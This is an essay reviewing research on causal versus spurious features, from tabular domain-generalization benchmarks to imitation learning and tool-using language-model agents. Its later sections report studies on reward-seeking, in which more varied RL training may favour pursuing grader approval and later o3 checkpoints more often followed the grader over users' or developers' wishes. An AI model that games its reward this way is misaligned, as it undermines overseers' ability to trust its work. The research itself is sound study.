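Eight tasks had enough training environments to test two causal methods, IRM and risk extrapolation, and neither improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it. Peters and colleagues had said that their method usually returns no causes when its assumptions fail, so this result suggests that the assumptions often fail in such data.

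### Objections to the tabular study

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal features and all features. They found that many of the supposedly causal features were among the least stable. In the income prediction task, the relation between income and a person's race or place of birth changed greatly between environments, while the relation between income and many features outside the causal set hardly changed. They conclude that the features had been wrongly classified or that important confounders were missing.

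Missing variables seem the more likely explanation. The theory guarantees stability only for the label given all its direct causes together, so a genuine cause can have an unstable relation to the label when another cause is absent from the data. If the effect of education on income depends on the local industries, and nobody recorded the industries, the relation between education and income will look unstable even if we are certain that education affects income. Nastl and Hardt make a related point with class sizes, which affected learning much more in Tennessee than in California.

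Their robustness checks address some mistakes in labelling features as causal, but cannot account for features that nobody recorded. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none of these feature sets beat using all the features. The 500 draws could cover nearly all of the 128 subsets of the seven features in the childhood lead task, but they cover almost none of the subsets of the 54 features in the voting task.

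The exception was the task of predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where removing the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new environment. That feature is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not favour causal predictors either.

Machlanski and colleagues also argue that the shifts were too mild. They simulated data from

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

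where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features and s sets the strength of their association with the label. (As written, the equation makes r look like a cause too, but the comparison depends only on the association.) They trained with s = 1. A regression on all the features did better when s stayed at 1 in the test data, and a regression on x alone did better when s became −1.

A complete reversal is an extreme test. Suppose that r is independent of x and that b·r and the noise each have variance 1. The expected squared loss is then 1 + (1 − s)² for the model that uses all the features and 1 + s² for the model that uses only the cause, so the ranking changes at s = 1/2.

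| Strength of association in the test data, s | All features | Cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The association has to lose half its strength before dropping the other features helps, just as the river gauge had to become more than 12 times as noisy. Nastl and Hardt also found in their own simulations that causal features were best only after a strong shift. They dispute only that ordinary tabular data meet the theory's assumptions, and they think its supporters should now produce real data sets on which causal methods do better.

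### Benchmarks that reward using every feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, think the benchmarks are at fault. On many of them, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate in the new environment. If we plot the two accuracies against each other on a suitable scale, with a dot for each model, the dots fall close to a rising line. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line".

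A method cannot rank higher on such a benchmark by discarding a spurious feature. For example, a classifier that uses both an animal's shape and the pasture might have 95% accuracy in the training environment, while one that uses shape alone has 90%. If every model lies near a rising line, the shape classifier will also have lower accuracy in the new environment, so the classifier that uses the pasture will rank higher. The shape classifier can rank higher only if the new environment disrupts the association between pasture and animal enough that models no longer lie near the line.

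Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a spurious feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They audited leading data sets and still found accuracy on the line in most of them. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break associations.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a network that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the network learned to rely on it. Patients without a tube are the ones who most need a diagnosis. A test set collected in the same way at another hospital would also include many images with tubes, so the network could pass it easily.

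Rejecting every data set on which ERM does well would be circular, because ERM could then only fail. A data set that shows accuracy on the line is a poor test of methods for removing spurious features, but it may still be evidence that harmful reversals are uncommon where people have collected data. Whether accuracies fall on a line also depends on which models people try. Teney and colleagues reported in 2023 that a more diverse selection of models produced other patterns on some real data sets.

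In the later study, on aggregation, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each data set and recorded which test examples each model got right. An algorithm then searched for a large subset of these examples on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution had lower accuracy. They used some of the models for the search and others to check the result. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below between the two accuracies.

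| Data set | Examples in the new environment | Size of subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays and −0.60 on the subset, which contains 77% of the images. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest. For the overall correlation to remain positive, accuracy on the other 23% of images must, roughly speaking, rise more than three times as steeply as it falls on the subset. The harm therefore affects most of the images, but accuracy on them falls fairly gradually.

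Because the researchers searched for these subsets, it is not surprising that they found some. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, since the pattern also held for models not used in the search. Random subsets had strong positive correlations, and the examples that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlations. However, these could have causes other than a spurious feature. For example, a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, so mislabelled test images could add to the effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to break the usual positive relationship.

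### Whether ERM already learns good enough features

Rosenfeld and colleagues, who had earlier criticised IRM, offered a different explanation for ERM's strong results. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) reports a simple experiment suggesting that ERM already learns features that would suffice in new environments, but lacks a robust way to combine them into a prediction. If so, methods that try to make a network learn different features address the wrong part of the problem, which would explain why they gain so little.

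This agrees with the results of last-layer retraining for planted features. Rosenfeld and colleagues also expect that retraining the last layer on a small amount of data from the new environment would give excellent results. Without such data, they propose adjusting the features of each training environment to a common standard and then fitting a single linear predictor. Their method did as well as or better than earlier ones on features from fine-tuned networks.

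However, good features do not remove the need for outside information. A network may represent both the lung and the chest tube, but minimising training loss will still favour using the tube. The mixed results of last-layer retraining suggest that the claim may also depend on the task.

### Whether the benchmarks contradict the theory

In theory, ERM and IRM should perform about equally well on much of DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in the coloured digits, a new environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to which image. Ahuja and colleagues proved that ERM and IRM approach the same predictor under that kind of shift. *OoD Bench* (2022) measured two distinct kinds of shift across many data sets and found that algorithms with strengths on one kind had limitations on the other, so an average over mixed benchmarks can hide which kind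 of shift a method handles well.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a similar explanation for their tables. If environments differ only in the proportions of people with each combination of recorded features, the best classifier is the same in all of them. For example, a region with more graduates needs no new classifier if people with the same recorded features have the same chance of a high income everywhere. An engineer in that situation should use every available feature.

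Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA as having a few spurious signals that shift strongly, whereas the shifts in DomainBed-style data are subtle and spread over many dimensions. The gap between ERM and other methods can be small even when spurious colours are added deliberately. In their version of Colored MNIST, with 2,000 training images, ERM reached 90.0% in the new environment, IRM 91.0% and a network trained on greyscale images 93.0%.

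The two bodies of work therefore mostly concern shifts of different sizes and kinds. The benchmarks are evidence against the stronger claim that an engineer who expects some unspecified change should restrict a model to causal features. Doing so would usually have lowered accuracy on the natural data sets that researchers have assembled so far. But these data sets are not a random sample of the changes models will encounter, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a change as damaging as the missing chest tubes will occur.

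If an engineer can label a few examples from the new environment, the size of the shift also determines whether causal knowledge is usable. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with plentiful old data, a small labelled sample from the new environment, and several sets of features that might be invariant. In favourable cases, knowing these sets cuts the number of new examples needed from the order of d/ε to the order of d, where d is the number of features and ε is the acceptable excess loss. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

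The saving depends on how far apart the candidates' losses are in the new environment. To pick out the best one, the gap has to be at least of the order of

ln(number of candidates) / (number of new examples)

With eight candidates, a handful of examples may be enough if the gap is 0.5, but a gap of 0.01 requires about 200. Kostin and colleagues prove that with fewer examples than this limit, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with unlimited data from the old environment. In their linear models, large shifts produce large gaps. When the shift is small, it is hard to tell from the data whether a causal predictor or ERM is better, but choosing the wrong one also does little harm.

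## Evidence from language models and agents

Most shifts in the natural data sets were too mild for spurious features to do much harm. A system that acts can itself cause larger shifts. If a model learns from records of what people did and then chooses actions, the situations it encounters depend on its own choices and may be unlike any in the records.

### The argument about scale

In 2022 Kirk and Krueger argued that this could limit the approach behind large language models, which was to train ever larger networks on ever more recorded data. Their argument has four premises:

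- Developers train these models by ERM on a fixed data set.
- Hidden confounders affect much of that data, so the training loss cannot fall to zero.
- ERM then learns associations that depend on where the data came from, as with shorts and ice cream, and adding more sources does not fix this.
- People will use the models to make decisions. The model's actions are interventions, and they will produce situations that the training data lack.

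Kirk and Krueger concluded that a model trained to minimise training loss may well be causally confused, meaning wrong about which parts of its environment cause which. They thought this confusion was likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts, but less likely to stop them from becoming highly competent.

The premise about fixed data is out of date. After training a model on text, developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than training on text and covers about a million environments. For example, the developers of the model Beam trained it on text with 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for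 four weeks, with more than 100 million attempts. Kirk and Krueger had described the later stage as much smaller than the first, and warned that collecting massive amounts of data from a model's own interactions might be impractical.

Kirk and Krueger also expected people to use language models less if the models behaved badly in new situations and nobody could fix it. Developers now sell these models as agents that search the web and run code, so any remaining causal confusion has not kept them out of use. Kirk and Krueger had also thought that flawed models might still be powerful and widely deployed.

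None of this shows that predicting recorded text would have been enough. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* starts from the same worry and argues that developers should scale up interaction instead of static data, because a model that acts has to predict what follows from its actions, P(X | do(A)). Developers have roughly done this, so the success of recent models is poor evidence against Kirk and Krueger's argument about static data.

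One of their own weaker examples was DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew red stop signs when asked for a green one in a field of red flowers, possibly because nearly all the stop signs in its training data were red. A reader suggested a narrower cause, which was that training had rarely required the component that matches captions to pictures to distinguish captions that differ only in which object has which colour. If so, a modest change to that training would probably fix the problem.

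### Three replies

The most common reply in the discussion of Kirk and Krueger's post was that text contains more than observations, because people often write about causality. They give general warnings about correlation and state particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides. One reader added that people also learn most of their science from books. Another objected that babies constantly run experiments, such as dropping things, and that a model trained on text has no equivalent. The response was that this play teaches basic physics, but people often misjudge statistical relationships among several variables until someone teaches them.

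The reply seems right but incomplete. One sentence reporting a randomised trial could show whether exercise affects mood or mood affects exercise, which ten million more rows of survey data would not reveal. However, such text covers only the questions that somebody has studied, and a model still has to apply what it has read when it acts. Kirk and Krueger accepted that models would learn to imitate human discussions of causality, but were more sceptical that models would use the same knowledge in their own internal reasoning.

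Another reply was that a model can learn both causal facts and spurious associations, because ERM does not force a choice between them. Knowing that people in shorts buy more ice cream helps a model predict sales records, and knowing that sunshine explains this helps it predict the text of a statistics textbook. This is a good objection to the claim that ERM leaves a model without causal knowledge, but it does not settle which of the two the model will rely on when it makes a decision. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks had learned what waterbirds look like but still relied on the background to classify images. Another reader thought that compression would eventually eliminate the spurious associations, but training loss does not measure the model's description length.

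Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more relevant data set, might repair the remaining confusion. One reader asked why a confused model could not fail at first in its new setting and then learn better. Kirk and Krueger answered that more ERM on new data may only teach the model the new spurious associations. In the example of the two towns, a model fine-tuned on data from the sunny one would make better forecasts there but would still associate shorts with ice cream. Training on the results of the model's own actions would be better, but they left open whether it would be enough.

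### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a network can learn to experiment purely from records of someone else's experiments. The simplest task has five variables, A to E, and a causal graph that changes in every episode. An expert sets each variable in turn and observes the others. The expert then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and sets whichever variable achieves this best. The network was trained only to predict the expert's actions.

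In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, the network chose its own actions on graphs where D was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence to E. It earned close to the maximum reward. Simple rules could also earn some reward, so the researchers compared the network's choices with those of four such rules, including repeating whichever action had produced the highest value and choosing by correlation alone. The network's choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of the rules'. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations that were not in its training data.

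The next experiment used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these properties determined the reward, and the network could alter an object to find out which. It learned more readily when it also had to predict short explanations, for example that an object was correct because its shape was unique. In one training set, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the network could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Networks trained to predict explanations about either shape or texture later chose objects by the property explained.

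The last test used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the relevant property was always one of two, followed by a test episode that depended on a third property. Chinchilla could solve the test episode only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The test was small, with three prompts per condition, and the researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the first two properties.

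These findings are consistent with the theorems about observational data, because the records contain interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. In the five-variable task, the network also had all the information that the expert acted on. To predict the expert's next action, it had to infer what the experiments had shown, so the causal strategy gave the lowest loss.

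The researchers acknowledge that their graphs were small and had no cycles, that they tailored the network's inputs and actions to each task, and that the network had to be able to intervene when tested. They expect training a model on its own actions to produce more robust strategies.

### Agents that imitate recorded behaviour

Most recorded behaviour is less informative than a careful experimenter's. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies behaviour cloning, which uses ERM to predict an expert's action from the expert's situation. In one example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can reach a low training loss by braking whenever the light is on. It drives badly on the road, because the light comes on only after it has braked. A network with the same design that never sees the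 dashboard, in training or on the road, drives well.

They tested this by training networks on the same demonstrations with and without the expert's previous action as an input. The action appeared as an extra number in simple control tasks and as a symbol on the screen in video games. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks without it approached the expert's performance, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the network with the extra symbol had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but played worse, so choosing the network with the lower loss would have meant choosing the worse player. The symbol evidently helped to predict the expert's next move, much as the gauge helped to predict the river.

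De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment on simulated driving. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without them, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when the networks drove the car, the one given past positions drove about half as far as the other and had nearly twice as many collisions.

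*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the network learns to repeat the previous action. Copying fits the training data better as decisions become more frequent. Suppose a driver presses or releases the brake once every five seconds. A network that always repeats the last action never presses the brake, yet it agrees with the driver 90% of the time at two decisions per second and 99% of the time at twenty.

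To find the right inputs, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of them. They then collected new interventional data, either by letting the network act with different subsets and comparing the rewards, or by asking the expert what to do when the subsets led to different actions.

Hidden confounders make imitation even harder. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour cloning can match the expert when there are no hidden confounders, and gives a driving example in which it fails because the expert saw something the imitator cannot. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) compared the ordinary versions of three imitation algorithms with versions that adjust for confounding. When the confounders had the same distribution as in the expert's data, both versions earned nearly the same reward, and sometimes the ordinary version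 earned more because the spurious input helped it. These agents were choosing their own actions, so even a trial run will not expose the problem if its conditions match those of the original data.

### When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

A language model can act by predicting what an expert would do next and then doing it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) explains how this goes wrong when the expert had information that the model lacks. In the training data, each of the expert's actions is evidence of that information. The model's own actions are not evidence of it, but the model still conditions on them as if they were.

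Take an invented example with two slot machines. One pays out on 75% of plays and the other on 25%, and nobody has told the model which is which. The expert in the records knew, and chose the better machine on 90% of plays. The model plays the left machine and loses. If it treats the choice as the expert's, the probability that the left machine is better is

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

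If it treats the choice as its own intervention, the choice carries no information and only the loss counts:

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.25

The error also grows with each play, because playing the left machine multiplies the model's odds in its favour by 9, while a loss divides them by only 3. After five losses in a row, the model's odds that the left machine is better would be 243 to 1 in favour, when the correct odds are 243 to 1 against.

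The predictor's inference is reasonable for the recorded players, since one who sticks with a losing machine probably does have a reason. When the predictor draws the same inference from its own choices, *Shaking the foundations* calls the result a delusion. Similarly, a language model that makes a false statement early in a text may continue as though a knowledgeable author had written that statement.

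The remedy is to treat each action as an intervention once the model has taken it, which requires a causal model. The paper shows that a network can learn to do this if a teacher supplies the right action for the situations the network itself gets into. Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general. If the expert had no hidden information, there is no delusion to correct, and according to the paper, many practical tasks are probably not much affected.

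### Whether larger models and more data help

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of people playing 3D video games. Each network received both the screen and the player's past key presses and mouse movements, so it could copy the player's last action instead of responding to the screen. They report that scale reduces this copying.

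They measured how much a network relied on the screen by replacing some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, leaving the recorded actions unchanged, and calculating how much the network's predictions changed. This score rose with the size of the network and the amount of data, except with the smallest data set, of 30 million frames.

They saw a similar effect in a toy problem, where an obstacle determines whether to brake and a light shows whether the car was braking a moment earlier. Deeper networks learned more quickly to brake for the obstacle rather than the light. A linear model made no progress, which is odd because a weight on the obstacle alone would classify every example correctly, so by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, gradient descent should get there eventually. Training may have stopped too soon.

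This is encouraging evidence about one kind of shortcut, but the score measures how much a network relies on the screen, not whether it relies on the right part of it. De Haan's brake light was on the dashboard, in view of the camera, so a network that braked whenever it saw the light would get a high score. Yue and colleagues also found that the score kept rising after a network had begun to overfit and its predictions of new gameplay had stopped improving.

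Scale can help in the toy problem because the obstacle alone is enough to predict braking, but it cannot help when copying is the best solution available. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) describes a robot controller with a component that could reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying an input, so no amount of data would have removed the shortcut. The paper also lists other robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. So far, each kind of failure has needed either its own fix or an expert available to answer questions throughout training. The paper calls causal confusion a standing hazard of imitation learning.

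The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) separates the two using noughts and crosses. One training set contained interventions on the players' moves, and another covered the same board positions but included only expert moves. Networks trained on interventions were better at predicting the results of moves they had never seen in every comparison. The advantage did not always extend to illegal moves, such as one player moving twice in a row. No intervention had changed whose turn it was, so a network could learn to work out the player from the board.

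### Spurious cues in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces a lot of interventional data, because the model tries different actions and observes the results. But it varies only its actions, not the questions, which come from the designers' data set and may contain spurious cues.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, demonstrated the problem with a 7-billion-parameter language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, where search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where code is useful, and rewarded it only for correct final answers. In each of the main runs, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. After training, they added the same cue to new maths problems and measured how often the model searched the web. The new problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems,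 and GSM8K, a separate set of school-level problems.

| Cue | DeepMath, without cue → with cue | GSM8K, without cue → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up web index number | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| An instruction to put the answer between tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

When the training questions had no cue, adding one to the test problems raised searches by less than two points. The model did not need the cue in training, because the wording of a question already shows whether it is about maths. The model's reliance on the cue is therefore a preference that training produced, like a network's reliance on grass when every photograph is sharp.

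Needless searches do not always make the answer wrong. The web index number lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 84.4% to 83.0%, so someone who checked only the final answers would hardly have noticed a change. The instruction about tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The effect depended on how reliable the cue was in training. In tests with the instruction about tags, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 12 to 22 points when at least 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, but by about 2 points or less when 70% or fewer were.

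When Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggested programming, such as a line from a Python notebook, to the maths problems, the cues had little effect, and the model did not start running code on factual questions. They think this is because the model never got better at the maths. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. They conclude that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well, so more capable agents may be more prone to such shortcuts.

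That is plausible, since training has to reward searches before it can link them to anything. But the evidence is limited to one tool that the model learned to use and one that it did not, with a single 30-step training run per condition. The meaning of the cue also mattered. Programming cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the model learned that task well.

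The researchers fixed this by having a second language model judge whether each tool use was necessary. Each unnecessary use reduced the reward by 0.5, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The cues then raised searches by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on the maths problems did not fall. As with data augmentation, the knowledge of what was irrelevant came from outside the training data.

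### Strategies that work in every environment

Varied training should weaken cues of this kind, because a cue that works in one environment fails in others, but it may strengthen traits the designers didn't want. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

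Suppose, as an invented example, that the odds of a strategy double with every 100 training steps in which it helps. Over 1,000 steps in one environment, the odds of a general strategy and of a local habit, which helps only in that environment, both grow by a factor of 1,024. If the designers split the same 1,000 steps evenly across ten environments, each local habit helps for only 100 steps, so its odds double. The general strategy helps in all ten, so its odds still grow by a factor of 1,024, and it would overtake the local habits even if it had started out 100 times rarer. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to prevail, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting point.

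Methods such as IRM look for whatever stays the same across environments, assuming that this is what the designers care about. In reinforcement learning, the link between the grader's approval and reward stays the same in every training environment. Approval usually goes with doing the intended task, but not when the grader makes a mistake. Kirk and Krueger warned that a causally confused model might competently pursue the wrong goal. A reward-seeking model could do so without being causally confused, because the grader's verdict is the direct cause of its reward.

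The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the second result does not refute the first, but it suggests that this kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking.

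### Answering causal questions and relying on causes

A model can give correct answers about causes and still act on spurious cues. Most language models could probably explain why a web index number is no reason to search the web for help with a maths problem. Yang and colleagues instead measured whether the number changed what the model did when the problem stayed the same.

Tests of causal reasoning usually score performance. *CausalGame* (2026) tests language models on causal thinking in 14 games. Run as agents, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max averaged between 66.9 and 68.0. GPT-5.5 averaged only 58.3 when prompted rather than run as an agent, but its prompted scores had a margin of 12.2 points, so the difference may be partly noise. The other three scored about the same either way. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores are weak evidence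 of what the best current models can do.

Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about how a model gets its answers. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one reasons soundly and the other uses a brittle shortcut. They cite data sets for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Models could often predict the label after seeing only one of the two sentences, which is not a sound way to judge how the two relate.

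Lee, Liu and their co-authors warn that current methods for looking inside a network often give inconsistent results, and that several different internal features can appear to explain the same behaviour. They imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors then also responds to men, and a researcher can find out which of the two it represents only by testing it on sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors.
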